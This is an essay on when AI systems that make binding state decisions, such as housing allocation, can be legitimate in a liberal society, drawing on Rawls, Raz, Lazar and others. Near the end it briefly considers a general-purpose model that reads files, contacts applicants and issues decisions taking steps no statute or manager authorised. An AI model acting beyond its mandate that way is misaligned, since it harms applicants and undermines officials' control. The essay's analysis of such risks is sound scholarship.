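# AI systems that make binding decisions for the state: when they are legitimate in a liberal society

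## What it means for an AI system to decide for the state

An AI authority is a public body whose binding decisions come wholly or mainly from an AI system. Governments already use automated systems in many of the areas where such a body could arise. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) lists the allocation of healthcare, housing, welfare and visas, as well as decisions on pre-trial detention, sentencing and parole. Often the system only supports an official who still makes the decision, whereas in an AI authority the system's output is, in practice, the decision. Lazar points out that a deep neural network, a simple statistical regression and an old-fashioned rule-based program can all raise the same political problems.

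A liberal state treats its citizens as free and equal and lets them live by different reasonable ideas of a good life. No group may therefore use the state's power over homes, incomes and liberty to impose its way of living on the rest. Philosophers have long argued about when human officials meet that standard. They now disagree about whether an AI authority can, partly because people mean different things by "decide", "neutral" and "legitimate".

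### Advice and binding decisions

An authoritative determination is a decision in the state's name that settles a person's rights, duties or entitlements and binds them unless someone with the power to overturn it does so. Suppose a woman with a bad hip applies for a disabled parking badge, and the council refuses it even though her doctor believes she cannot manage without one. The doctor's opinion is evidence about her hip, but the refusal changes what she may do. If she parks in a reserved bay, a warden can fine her, and it will be no defence that the doctor was right.

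Philosophers call the doctor a theoretical authority and the council a practical one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), most theorists hold that the directives of a legitimate practical authority give "content-independent" reasons, meaning that the reason to comply comes from who issued the directive and not from its merits. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz adds that such a directive pre-empts other reasons. Within its scope, it replaces some of the considerations a person would otherwise weigh, rather than adding to them. The woman can therefore ignore bad advice, but she can only contest a bad determination.

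The distinction between advising and deciding is less clear when officials never reject the advice. An official who approves every recommendation unread has left the decision to the system, and the word "mainly" in the definition of an AI authority covers this case. In a milder case, American judges have used COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, when deciding whom to detain before trial. The judge still makes the decision, but Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that the program in effect transferred some of the state's power over detention to a private firm.

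### How power travels from a statute to a system

Suppose a city owns fewer flats than there are households applying for them. The legislature creates a housing authority by statute and directs it to house those in greatest need while keeping neighbourhoods stable. The authority's managers buy an AI system from a private firm. The system reads each application, ranks the households, and sends out the offers and refusals. A household that disagrees can appeal to a small panel of officials, but if it does not appeal, the refusal stands.

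People exercise discretion well before the system ranks anyone. The legislators chose the aims but left "need" undefined, perhaps because they could not have agreed on a definition. The managers must therefore define it, deciding whether illness counts for more than overcrowding and whether a grandmother who lives with the family is part of the household. The firm's engineers then choose which records the system learns from, what it should predict and which mistakes to tolerate. Finally, the system learns patterns from past cases and uses them to distinguish between applicants in ways that no person ever wrote down. The appeal panel also has discretion, but only over the households that appeal.

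The engineers' part in deciding for the state is the easiest to overlook, because their choices look technical. In a pre-trial system, someone must decide how many people the courts may wrongly hold in order to wrongly release fewer, and reasonable people differ on that. Stone and Mittelstadt observe that outside suppliers make such policy choices without going through any process that would entitle them to. The problem is worse when many courts use the same system. Lazar writes that before COMPAS, no individual could influence bail decisions across several American jurisdictions except through legislatures and courts. With COMPAS, he writes, Northpointe's chief executive could do so by preferring one understanding of fairness to another.

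According to Stone and Mittelstadt, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich denies that AI needs new legitimation when the state uses it inside institutions that already coerce people. They reply that a change in who holds power, or in the kind of power they hold, creates a new relationship that must be justified, regardless of the amount of coercion. Their reply seems right about the housing firm. It is much weaker where an agency writes its own points scheme and a computer only adds up the points, and Stone and Mittelstadt themselves accept that powers which are already legitimate do not need to be legitimated again.

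Lazar thinks that a program which applies fixed rules is a tool, and that the people who installed it hold the power. He thinks that a system may exercise power itself once its behaviour comes from its own learning and it runs at a speed and scale that its owners cannot effectively control. It does not have to be conscious or a moral agent to do so. The distinction matters to the refused household because it affects whether any person could have decided otherwise and can now answer for the result.

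### What the system aims at

An objective function is the formula or stated goal that defines which outcomes a system treats as better. If the formula gives a high score to allocations that reduce overcrowding, the system will search for them, and no other consideration will affect the result unless someone has included it in the formula.

A housing authority cannot directly measure most of what it cares about, such as need. The engineers therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal, such as the number of nights a household has spent in an emergency shelter. The proxy can fail to track the goal. A mother who sleeps on her sister's sofa to keep her children out of the shelter may need a flat badly but score low. Lazar describes the same problem on social media, where platforms that optimised for user engagement, which is easy to count, ended up spreading misinformation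 that radicalised people.

An agency can also use a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, instead of a formula. It might instruct the model in ordinary prose to house the families in greatest distress, be fair and keep communities together. The model still has goals, in the sense that it favours some outcomes over others. But these goals are not written as a formula, so nobody can look up how much weight the model gives to illness against overcrowding. Managers would have to infer the weights from how it ranks a large number of cases. The developer also influences the model's behaviour. Lazar notes that OpenAI's models refuse requests that break the company's terms of service, which he regards as a way of governing users. A public body that adopts such a model takes on some of the developer's rules along with its own.

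### People who disagree, and groups that want their way

A conception of the good is a person's or group's view of what makes a life worth living, religious or not. One applicant to the housing authority may want three generations under one roof within walking distance of a mosque, while another wants a small flat, no obligations and the freedom to leave next year. Neither is unreasonable. The American philosopher John Rawls attributed such disagreement to what he called the burdens of judgment. He argued that moral and political questions are hard and people bring different experiences to them, so sensible people who reason in good faith will still reach different answers. Shared goals are aims that people can endorse despite these differences, such as safety or the relief of hardship.

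Some disagreements are about advantage more than about how to live. A sectional interest is one held by part of society, such as a party, class, faith, region or firm, and not shared by the rest. There is nothing wrong with having such an interest, as tenants do in low rents and landlords do in high ones. In *The Federalist 10*, a 1787 essay defending the proposed United States Constitution, James Madison worried about the danger of faction, by which he meant a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, who share a passion or interest that runs against the rights of others or the lasting interests of the whole community. He counted religious zeal among the causes of faction, but thought the unequal distribution of property was the most common and durable one.

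Madison saw no way to remove the causes of faction. A government would have to abolish liberty, which he thought worse than faction itself, or give everyone the same opinions, which he thought impossible. He also didn't trust lawmakers to be impartial. He argued that nobody may judge their own case, yet when a legislature passes a law about private debts, creditors and debtors sit in it as judges. He concluded that a government could only control the effects of faction. The majority can vote down a minority faction, which will then be unable to "execute and mask its violence under the forms of the Constitution". He relied on the size of the republic to guard against a majority faction. A large republic holds so many interests, spread so widely, that a majority will seldom share an unjust aim or manage to act on it together.

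Neither safeguard carries over easily to the housing authority. Suppose a developers' lobby persuades the engineers to count "neighbourhood stability" in a way that keeps poor families out of certain districts. The lobby does not have to win a vote on that setting. It also does not have to organise supporters across the city, because one system applies the setting to every applicant.

### Two meanings of neutrality

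A state that may not take sides between conceptions of the good has to be neutral in some sense. *Liberal neutrality on the good* describes how supporters of this ideal see it as an extension of religious tolerance. They think a state that stays out of disputes between churches should also stay out of disputes about what gives value to life. Neutrality of this kind can mean two quite different things.

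Neutrality of justification requires that the state not justify its actions by claiming that one conception of the good is better than another. Neutrality of outcome is stronger, and requires that state action leave no conception of the good better or worse off than another. A law that makes every motorcyclist wear a helmet is neutral in justification, since a Sikh, a Catholic and an atheist can all see the point of preventing head injuries. But the law is not neutral in outcome, because a Sikh whose faith requires a turban has to choose between the faith and the motorcycle, while most other riders lose only a little comfort.

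Some governments soften the effect with exemptions. Under the Government of Alberta's *Sikh helmet exemption*, Sikhs over 18 who wear a turban may ride a motorcycle without a helmet. This removes the burden on them, but it makes a safety rule's application depend partly on religion, and a rider with a deep but secular attachment to riding bareheaded gets no exemption. Almost no law seems able to achieve full neutrality of outcome, which is one reason most philosophers who defend state neutrality mean neutrality of justification.

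Others, called perfectionists, reject the ideal itself and hold that the state may promote some ways of living because they are better. Contemporary perfectionists generally do not want the state to pursue any religious doctrine, according to the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics' *Perfectionism* (2022).

### Being believed and being entitled

"Legitimate" also has two meanings. The sociologist Max Weber used it in the descriptive sense, in which a regime is legitimate when the people under it believe in its right to rule, whether because of tradition, the ruler's charisma or trust in its legality. Normative legitimacy is being morally entitled to hold and use power, whether or not anyone believes it. Someone who calls police use of facial recognition illegitimate, an example from Stone and Mittelstadt, is making a normative claim.

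Stone and Mittelstadt expect descriptive and normative legitimacy to differ more often when automated systems decide, because people stop questioning what they deal with every day, computers give an impression of objectivity, and suppliers keep the workings secret. The argument is plausible, but their examples of misplaced trust are companies such as Enron and Volkswagen. These show that the public can be badly wrong about an institution, but not how often it is wrong about AI. Descriptive legitimacy is still useful because officials who fear losing public support may change their conduct.

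Normative legitimacy also differs from justice, at least on Rawls's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out. Legitimacy is a weaker requirement, so a legitimate institution can act unjustly. If the housing authority wrongly refuses one family, it may still have been entitled to make the decision.

We can assess whether an AI system is entitled to decide for the state by asking three questions that Lazar separates about any power: what it is used for, how it is used, and who holds it. For the housing authority, the "what" question is whether the flats go to people who need them. The "how" question is whether the system treats like cases alike, whether a refused family can find out why and challenge the decision, and whether anyone can remove the people responsible for persistent failures. The "who" question is whether those who set the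 priorities had the right to set them.

Good answers to the first two questions can leave the third unanswered. During the COVID-19 pandemic, contact-tracing apps on most phones depended on a protocol from Google and Apple, and the two companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not support tracing by health workers. Lazar objects that the public health authorities of democracies should have made that choice, and he leaves aside whether the companies chose well. Stone and Mittelstadt similarly point out that being better with money than your friend does not entitle you to run your friend's finances. Some theorists disagree and hold that power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends at least as well as any feasible alternative could.

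The main views of AI authorities differ on how much each question matters. On the most permissive view, a lawful mandate and good results are enough, so a housing authority is legitimate if the legislature properly created it and it houses people well. Defenders of public reason also want the system's goals to be justified by reasons that all reasonable citizens can accept despite their deeper disagreements. Sceptics answer that no system can be neutral about the good life, because any ranking of households favours some ways of living. Those who insist on democratic authorisation hold that the people under the system must authorise it through a process in which citizens have equal influence, and must remain able to resist it.

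## The view that a lawful mandate and good results are enough

On the most permissive view, the legislature makes the political choice of who gets priority for a flat, and the AI system applies that choice to each household. If the system does this more accurately and consistently than officials would, defenders of this view see no reason to object to a machine making the decision. They argue that a family that loses out to a needier one has lost nothing it had a right to, and that it no longer has to worry that the outcome depended on which official handled its file.

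This view is attractive in a liberal state because the legislature can forbid an AI system from giving any weight to a family's religion, whereas an official who dislikes large religious families can quietly rate them lower.

### Applying a principle that people have settled

The legal scholar John Zerilli makes this case in Just Security's *Process Rights and the Automation of Public Services through AI*. He expects people to keep control of the ethical and political principles behind public spending for the foreseeable future. But once they have settled a principle for a particular agency and problem, he thinks automated procedures will almost always apply it better than a person or team could.

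The law would have to change to allow this. People can challenge a decision in court because of how an official reached it, and Zerilli thinks that three of the procedural rights they rely on fit machines badly. One is the right to a reasonable decision. Courts judge reasonableness by human standards, so they could throw out a good decision because the system reached it on grounds that look bizarre. His example is AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and made one move that struck observers as very unlike a human's.

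He also expects the right to a decision by the properly authorised person to change. If an official defers to a machine out of habit, this is improper delegation in law and the decision is void. Zerilli and his colleagues conjecture that some systems will become so much better than the officials working with them that human intervention will make the service worse. Insisting on the existing right would then set one person's claim against everyone else's interest in good decisions.

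The right to individual consideration would also shrink. An official with discretion may not "fetter" it by committing in advance to treat every case alike. Zerilli argues that human judgment tends towards noise, the unequal treatment of equals, while machine judgment tends towards rigidity, the equal treatment of unequals. Because the rule against fettering addresses only rigidity, he would relax it and accept a small move from individualised justice towards plain equality. People with unusual lives would lose out, such as a man who needs a spare room because he fosters children at a few hours' notice, when the form has no box for this.

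A legislature could authorise each system by statute, but Zerilli would prefer a more general reform. He wants legality to depend less on whether an official surrendered discretion and more on how the agency bought and tested the system. The agency would need documents certifying where the system came from and how well it works. It would also have to disclose any commercial interests and assess the system's likely effects on people in the setting where it will operate. He believes these checks would preserve the values behind the old rights, though he calls this conjecture.

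Zerilli's proposal brings the engineers' choices under legal scrutiny, which an ordinary appeal seldom does, but it does less for any one applicant. Suppose a system decides 50,000 housing applications a year and gets 98 percent of them right. It would probably pass any sensible validation, yet 1,000 households would receive a wrong decision, and each would need a way to reopen its own case. Zerilli does not include the right to be heard among the three he expects to change, so his scheme could keep an appeal, but the appeal would have to do more than confirm that the system is certified. Procurement is also hard to police, and *The Automated State* (Engstrom 2024) lists its oversight problems among critics' worries about government use of AI.

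### Automation as the ideal of administrative law

Much of administrative law exists because legislatures hand power to officials who may misuse it or do the job badly. The American legal scholar Cary Coglianese suggests that algorithms might be more faithful agents of democratic institutions. If he is right, automation would fulfil the ideal of administrative law, in which neutral administrators carry out what the legislature decided.

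He reasons that a national programme depends on thousands of officials, any of whom can drift from the statute, whereas a system always follows the same instructions and has no career to protect. Such a system also needs a goal precise enough to express mathematically, which may push legislators to say more clearly what they want. Human officials leave plenty of room for improvement. Coglianese cites a 2011 study of one office of the US Social Security Administration, where the fifteen most active judges granted from under 10 percent to over 90 percent of claims. Differences in caseload may explain some of that gap, but surely not all of it.

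He uses an analogy to answer the complaint that nobody can explain how a complex system reached its decision. An inspector can penalise a company for storing food too warm without knowing how a thermometer works, as long as the thermometer is accurate. An agency could likewise defend its system by disclosing the system's goal and showing that the system meets it at least as well as the existing process.

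Anyone can check a thermometer against another one, but testers have no independent measure of housing need to check the system's rankings against. If they compare the rankings with officials' past decisions, they measure how closely the system agrees with the officials it is meant to improve on. If they use a new definition of need, someone must first choose that definition, which is a political decision. The thermometer analogy works much better for narrow factual questions, such as whether an applicant's income is below a limit.

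Coglianese worries that an automated state could be smarter and more accountable but less empathetic. He would rather courts develop a right to human empathy than a right to a human decision, because human decisions can be cold as well as wrong.

### Sætra's magical decision box

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, considers a more ambitious arrangement in which AI makes policy as well as applying it. He argues from three premises. The first is that a society should judge policies by its own fundamental moral values, and that the first purpose of politics is to find those values. The second is that society should adopt the best policies by that measure. The third, which he offers as a possibility, is that AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies in certain complex fields. He does not think current AI could support a full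 technocracy.

To separate the political question from the technical one, Sætra imagines a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. A society gives the box goals and constraints, and it returns policies. In rigorous tests it beats human experts and makes no major errors, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra then considers five objections to putting it in charge.

One objection is that people need politics. On a common reading of Aristotle, human beings fulfil their nature by governing themselves, so good policies made by an AI system would still leave them worse off. Sætra answers that Aristotle also ranked the philosopher's life above the statesman's, and that few citizens are very active in politics now. He thinks more people might take part if politics concerned only basic values, but he concedes that this may not satisfy those who believe people need to participate fully.

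Another objection is that people will not regard a government as legitimate if they have no part in it. Sætra replies that under his scheme everyone would be equally free to debate the direction of society and equally excluded from making detailed policy. He also cites WeBuildAI, a project in which participants helped design the algorithm for a food donation service. The service became more efficient, and the participants thought it fairer. But good results may not secure descriptive legitimacy, which is what the objection is about. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, points out that social media gave far more people the means to speak and organise, but the public still disputed the companies' right to set the rules.

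Some critics argue that machines cannot be moral and so should not make decisions that affect people's lives. Sætra responds that this argument would rule out self-driving cars and even brake assistance, and that a machine that cannot be moral cannot be immoral either. The brake example proves little about AI authorities, since a person can welcome help with braking and still object when a machine refuses them a home on the state's behalf.

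On transparency, Sætra observes that politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, and judge them by results. The philosopher John Danaher objects that tolerating some opacity today is no reason to accept a more serious kind. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* gives Sætra some support, arguing that opacity undermines legitimacy only where it leads to further violations of the public's rights or of duties towards the public. Still, judging by results suits policies better than decisions about individuals. A government can check whether a new tax raised revenue, but it won't know that it wrongly refused a particular family unless someone can find out why the system refused them.

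To ensure that someone answers for the AI system's mistakes, Sætra would hold its producers legally responsible or create a human council to supervise it. His defence also depends on people keeping democratic control of society's fundamental goals, monitoring the system for bias and other unintended effects, and being able to step in when it fails. He notes that the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted many models trained on normal behaviour.

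The thought experiment leaves out a large part of the problem because its box has no maker. Nobody gains power over anyone else when a society consults a device of unknown origin, but a housing authority buys its system from a firm. Sætra accepts this, and writes that any real system will reflect its creators' values and that most creators have profit in mind. He has since sounded more cautious about technocracy, suggesting in a podcast interview, Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, that "we should be wary of trying to go all out".

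### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz gives the best-known philosophical support for judging an authority by what it achieves. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority must help the people under it do what they already have reason to do. The argument runs roughly as follows, with the last step applying it to AI.

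1. People have reasons to act in certain ways before any authority tells them to.
2. An authority should base its directives on those reasons (the dependence condition).
3. An authority is justified over a person if she would act on her reasons better by following its directives than by following her own judgment (the normal justification condition).
4. This holds only where acting on the right reasons matters more than deciding for oneself (the independence condition).
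5. Where an authority meets these conditions, its directive replaces the person's own weighing of the reasons it covers.
6. So if an AI authority meets the conditions for a person on some matter, its determinations on that matter bind her.

Nothing in the first five steps requires the authority to be human. A household on the waiting list has good reason to let needier families go first, but it has little idea who they are. If the system can identify them, the household follows that reason better by accepting the ranking than by moving into the first empty flat it finds. The independence condition also seems to hold, because nobody has a strong claim to decide alone who gets public housing. A system that assigned people spouses would fail this condition even if the marriages were happy.

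The test applies person by person, so the same system could have authority over one applicant and not another. People may also need to be able to tell whether the system has authority over them. Kirby, in *The Service Conception*, finds it hard to say whether Raz presupposes that a person must reliably believe the authority meets the test. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, attributes a condition of this kind to Raz and criticises his account for it. If the condition stands, an AI system whose error rates were secret would lack authority even if it ranked everyone perfectly. Applicants would not have to understand how the system works, because independent test results could give them good grounds for trusting it.

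Other philosophers think Raz leaves out what is special about the state. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority* that the normal justification condition does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. Raz himself examines whether political authority requires a special bond between government and governed, perhaps through consent or membership of a community. The second step raises a further difficulty for an AI authority. Reasonable people disagree about which reasons apply to them, so someone must settle that before anyone can measure how well a system serves those reasons. Because Raz was a perfectionist, he did not need the answer to be neutral between conceptions of the good.

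### Where the law runs out

No legislature can foresee every case, so officials regularly have to decide matters the statute doesn't address. Joseph Heath defends the civil service in *The Machinery of Government* (2020). According to Turner and Mazur's *Response* (2025), Heath praises the morality of bureaucrats and connects their neutrality to a commitment to Pareto optimality. An arrangement is Pareto optimal when nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off.

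A liberal can see why this principle would guide an official without partisanship. Suppose one tenant has a large flat near the mosque and wants a small one by the station, while another wants the reverse. If they swap, each is better off by her own standards, and the official has not had to judge whose way of life is better. An AI system could follow this principle too, probably better than any official, because it could search thousands of tenancies for chains of swaps that nobody would find by hand, if tenants had told it what they want.

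The principle does not settle the harder question of who gets the next empty flat. If two families want it, giving it to either is Pareto optimal, because taking it away would make that family worse off. The principle rules out only leaving the flat empty. The system would need another principle to choose between the families, and if the statute does not provide one, the managers or engineers will choose one.

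Turner and Mazur think the appeal to Pareto optimality is an ideology that reassures the public and gives bureaucrats a convenient vocabulary for justifying their discretion. They recall that the political scientist Carl Friedrich praised the superior morality of German bureaucrats and predicted that they would stop National Socialism, then had to admit that they had not. Turner and Mazur are suspicious of people with interests of their own. A program has no such interests, but the people who configure it do, and they too could present a contested choice of settings as mere efficiency.

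### Managing a friend's money

Stone and Mittelstadt reject the idea that good results can give anyone the right to hold power. They use the example of a friend whose money you would manage better than your friend does. Even if you care about your friend and would follow a fair procedure, you have no right to manage the money. They conclude that people still have a moral complaint against an authority that only performs well.

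Raz can answer this example with his independence condition. Running your own finances is part of running your own life, and doing it yourself may matter more than doing it well. Housing differs because applicants cannot each decide who gets the same flat. Somebody has to decide for all of them, so the realistic alternative to the system is an official.

The example also leaves out the lawful mandate. Your friend never appointed you, but the legislature created the housing authority. Because Stone and Mittelstadt exempt powers that are already legitimate, their example refutes the claim that good results are enough, but not the claim that a lawful mandate and good results are enough together. The dispute is then about what the mandate covers. A statute that requires the authority to house those in greatest need may cover a manager's definition of need. It much less clearly covers an engineer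 at a private firm who decides how many needy families the system may wrongly refuse, particularly if no legislator knew that anyone would have to decide this. Those who insist on democratic authorisation would want more than a clearer statute.

Good results can matter even when an institution has no right to rule. Stone and Mittelstadt consider the laws against murder in apartheid South Africa. The regime was illegitimate, but preventing murder was a strong enough reason to permit it to enforce those laws. Likewise, a city might be right to keep a defective housing authority running for a month if the alternative were housing nobody, but that would not make the authority legitimate.

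### Expertise and results

The usual American justification for giving power to agencies is that they have expertise and flexibility that legislatures lack. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, argue that agencies give up both when they hand decisions to software they do not understand. They suggest that if officials add nothing, the legislature might as well hire the software company directly.

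In 2016, the Arkansas Department of Human Services stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled people needed and used an algorithm instead. The algorithm reduced one amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". In court, the agency and its partners admitted that they had missed errors the claimants found, and that they had often lacked the expertise to detect them. In Michigan, the state used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud. After a review completed in 2017, the state reversed 64 percent of the fraud cases and promised to refund $21 million.

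Defenders of the permissive view can answer that they would condemn these systems too, since the results were terrible. Calo and Citron acknowledge that the cases that reach court are presumably among the worst, although many other failures may never get there. They accept that officials could in principle become experts in the systems they use and keep enough discretion to correct those systems, but are sceptical after two decades of evidence. They do not oppose automation itself, and want agencies to choose technology that strengthens the agencies' own expertise.

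Stone and Mittelstadt object that expertise affects how well officials use power but cannot by itself show that they should hold it. Expertise still matters to the permissive view for a more practical reason. Its defenders say legitimacy depends on good results, and the Arkansas officials could not tell that their own results were bad.

Evidence of success is also selective, because researchers tend to publish systems that work. *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a system for allocating public health resources in Thailand. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by receiving rewards for better outcomes. The designers kept competing aims separate instead of combining them into a single score, so that people could see the trade-offs and deliberate about them. They conclude that algorithms can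 outperform traditional approaches, but that better performance does not automatically make them legitimate. Because their design leaves the final judgment to people, the study supports using AI as an adviser more than as an authority. A housing authority could not use the study to estimate how many individual applicants a system would wrongly refuse.

### Staying within the mandate

A system could be accurate on average and still do things that no law permits. Colorado's benefits system applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through the required public consultation. As Calo and Citron recount, it ended Medicaid coverage for breast cancer patients based on income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. It also denied food stamps to people with past drug convictions, which broke Colorado law. Programmers usually introduce such errors by accident or through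 inattention. A lawyer with access to the written rules could at least compare them with the statute, but a system that has learned its own patterns from past cases has no written rules to compare.

The risk grows as an agency allows a system to do more. A program that can only rank households has little room to exceed its instructions, but a general-purpose model that reads files, contacts applicants and issues decisions could take many steps that no statute or manager had authorised. The testing that Zerilli recommends might catch some of these faults before the agency relied on the model. But a city housing department may not have the staff to test a model thoroughly, and a certificate issued at purchase would not cover the supplier's later updates.

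## The view that the system's goals need reasons all citizens can accept

A legislature could lawfully tell the housing authority to give married couples priority on the ground that marriage is the best way to live, and an accurate system would carry out that instruction without error. On the permissive view, an unmarried mother who dropped down the list as a result would have little to complain about. Defenders of public reason think she has a serious complaint, because the state has used its power over her housing to act on a belief she can reasonably reject. In their view, the system's accuracy only helps the state do this more effectively.

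Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, borrows the philosopher David Estlund's example of a Pope with a direct line to God. Even then, the state could not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists. The same would apply to Sætra's magical decision box if a government asked it how people should live. Even if the box were always right, people who reasonably doubted its answers would have to live by beliefs they did not share.

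### From disagreement to a duty to give reasons

Rawls's argument begins with the burdens of judgment, his explanation of why sensible people disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* lists six of them. Evidence is often complex and conflicting. People give the same considerations different weights, and their life experience affects those weights. Concepts are vague, there are often good points on both sides, and no institution can make room for every value. Two conscientious officials could read the same housing file and disagree about whether a father's depression matters more than his children's shared bedroom, even if neither is biased or badly informed.

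Rawls concludes that free institutions normally produce lasting disagreement about religion, philosophy and morality. Citizens still have to make laws that bind one another. Rawls's liberal principle of legitimacy, which *reasonable pluralism and the domain of the political* quotes, permits them to use political power only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal, can reasonably be expected to endorse.

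Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, applies the same idea to particular laws. People who use political power must sincerely believe that their reasons are sufficient and reasonably think that other citizens might accept them. He calls this reciprocity. It rules out terms that others would accept only because they were dominated or manipulated. Rawls mentions Michael Servetus, a theologian burned for heresy in Calvin's Geneva. Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him, but nobody could expect him to accept the reason. An AI authority could fail in the same way if it explained a refusal clearly but based it on a belief the applicant has no reason to share.

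The reasons need to be acceptable only to reasonable citizens, those who will propose fair terms, keep to them if others do, and accept the burdens of judgment. A landlord who thinks one race inferior to another therefore has no veto over housing law. Reasonable citizens can appeal to political values, such as equal basic liberties and fair opportunity, and to facts that are not in serious dispute. They can't rely on a complete philosophy of life, even a secular one. Rawls says the ideal of the self-examining, independent individual can't serve as a justification, because many religious citizens may reject it. The housing authority could not justify favouring people who live alone by claiming that independence is the highest form of life, or favouring large families by claiming that God wants them.

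Philosophers disagree about whether citizens must share the reasons or only the conclusion. Suppose a Muslim tenant supports priority for homeless families as a religious duty, while her atheist neighbour supports it because he thinks society should insure everyone against bad luck. Rawls thinks they also need a justification that each can recognise as relevant from the other's point of view. Convergence theorists, such as Gerald Gaus, think each needs only a sufficient reason of their own. Convergence makes agreement easier to reach but seems less useful to people designing an AI authority. The rule will not clearly cover some cases, such as a family staying in a hotel, and people who support it for different reasons may want it applied differently there.

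### Larmore's argument from respect

The philosopher Charles Larmore bases state neutrality on the respect people owe one another when they use force. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that forcing people to obey by threats alone treats them merely as objects of coercion and ignores their distinctive capacity as persons. Respecting a person requires that any coercion rest on principles that are "as justifiable to that person as they presumably are to us". A principle that rests on a disputed idea of the good life is not equally justifiable to those who reasonably reject that idea. The state should therefore not justify its coercion by such ideas, a position called neutrality of justification.

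This argument applies even to a housing authority that refuses someone a flat. The refusal is not a threat, but the state backs it with force, since the police will remove a family that moves into an empty flat without permission. Larmore's argument, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, also covers relationships in which coercion is only possible. The same entry raises the worry that some decisions, such as which marriages the state recognises and how it spends lottery proceeds, look like proper subjects for public reason even though they may coerce nobody. For benefits with no connection to force, defenders can appeal to justice. On that account, citizens who cooperate as equals need a shared point of view from which each can check that the terms are fair, and those terms cover the division of benefits as well as the use of threats.

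Larmore (1987), in *Liberalism and the Neutrality of the State*, also praises bureaucracy for being predictable. An investment banker may care more about knowing what the central bank will do than knowing that it will do the morally correct thing. Larmore thinks predictability is a moral demand on government, and that public rules that leave little room for conflicting instructions help to meet it. This supports automating a published points scheme, but gives much less support to a system that learns its own patterns, because a household could not work out in advance where it would stand.

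### How far the duty extends

Rawls requires public reasons for constitutional essentials, which cover the structure of government and citizens' basic rights, and for matters of basic justice, which cover the distribution of important resources such as income and wealth. On other questions, he allows citizens and legislators to vote according to their wider beliefs.

This limit matters for AI authorities because most of their decisions would have little to do with constitutional questions. Suppose a council uses a system to award grants to local clubs, and sets it to prefer choirs to boxing gyms because councillors think music is more elevating. Rawls's limit would probably allow this. Jonathan Quong, another philosopher of public reason, would require public reasons for ordinary decisions as well.

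The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds three possible arguments for the limit in Rawls's work. They appeal to the special importance of society's main institutions, to citizens' most basic interests, and to the need for public reason to be complete, meaning able to resolve the questions it is applied to. Quong denies that any of these justifies the limit. If citizens owe one another acceptable reasons because they are free and equal, it is hard to see why they should stop owing them when the stakes are lower. The boxers, for example, still pay taxes to a council that has officially declared their pastime inferior. Other critics doubt that anyone can draw the line, since almost everything a government does has some effect on rights or resources.

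The argument from completeness is harder to dismiss, because shared reasons may be unable to settle many small questions. But that is a poor reason to ignore shared reasons when they can settle one. The council, for example, could easily choose between clubs by membership or need.

### What an agency has to justify

Binns starts from accountability when he applies public reason to automated decisions. He defines a decision-maker as accountable to someone if it must justify its conduct to that person and may face a sanction if the justification is inadequate. For instance, a bank that automatically refuses a loan may have to explain its system to the customer and reprocess the application if the explanation is inadequate.

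Binns points out that people who demand accountability seldom say what would make a justification adequate. If a bank can justify its system to a customer by its own standards alone, accountability becomes a formality. But if the customer's standards decide, anyone with unusual beliefs can block even an accurate and ethical system. He proposes requiring reasons that all reasonable people could accept, whether or not the bank and the customer actually do.

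The housing authority must therefore justify at least three things. The first is the system's target, including any limits on how the system may pursue it. Binns warns that having a system maximise an outcome without suitable constraints could violate public reason in many ways. For example, a system designed only to minimise unpaid rent might learn to refuse the poor. The second is the data, including where the records came from and what the engineers assumed when they built a model from them. The third is the trade-offs, such as how often the system wrongly refuses or accepts people and where it sets the cut-off between refusal and acceptance.

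Some of these justifications concern knowledge more than values. Binns discusses a European Union court case about insurance, in which being a woman was correlated with careful driving but did not cause it. Some people think correlation is a weaker ground than causation for treating individuals differently. Under public reason, it would then matter whether the claimed causal link is widely accepted or reasonably disputed.

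Public reason can also count against the person who complains. Binns imagines landlords who have long favoured tenants of one religion. A scoring system trained on their decisions might copy the preference without anyone intending it, and automating the preference would not make it acceptable. If the engineers remove the preference, a tenant who used to benefit may find it harder to get a home. Others need not accept his complaint, because his religion was never a good reason for preferring him.

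Binns considers the objection that this requirement is redundant because democratic laws already limit what an agency may do. He answers that legislators cannot foresee how every system will develop, and that having to state a system's goals and constraints may expose an otherwise unnoticed breach of the law. He also suggests that when a system is opaque, knowing its goal may matter more than knowing how it reaches each output, and that an agency may fail the test by default if it can say only that a neural network produced the decision. Relying on the goal works best when the goal is a formula, and much less well for a language model, because the model's written instructions do not show how it weighs one need against another.

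### Two goals for the housing authority

Suppose the authority's first goal is to house families whose present homes endanger their health. The woman who wants three generations of her family in one home near a mosque and the man who wants a small flat and no obligations both need their health to live as they choose. The goal is one of what Rawls calls measures to ensure that all citizens have adequate all-purpose means to use their freedoms. Citizens can accept it without holding any particular belief about the best way to live, so it meets the requirement that goals have reasons all citizens can accept.

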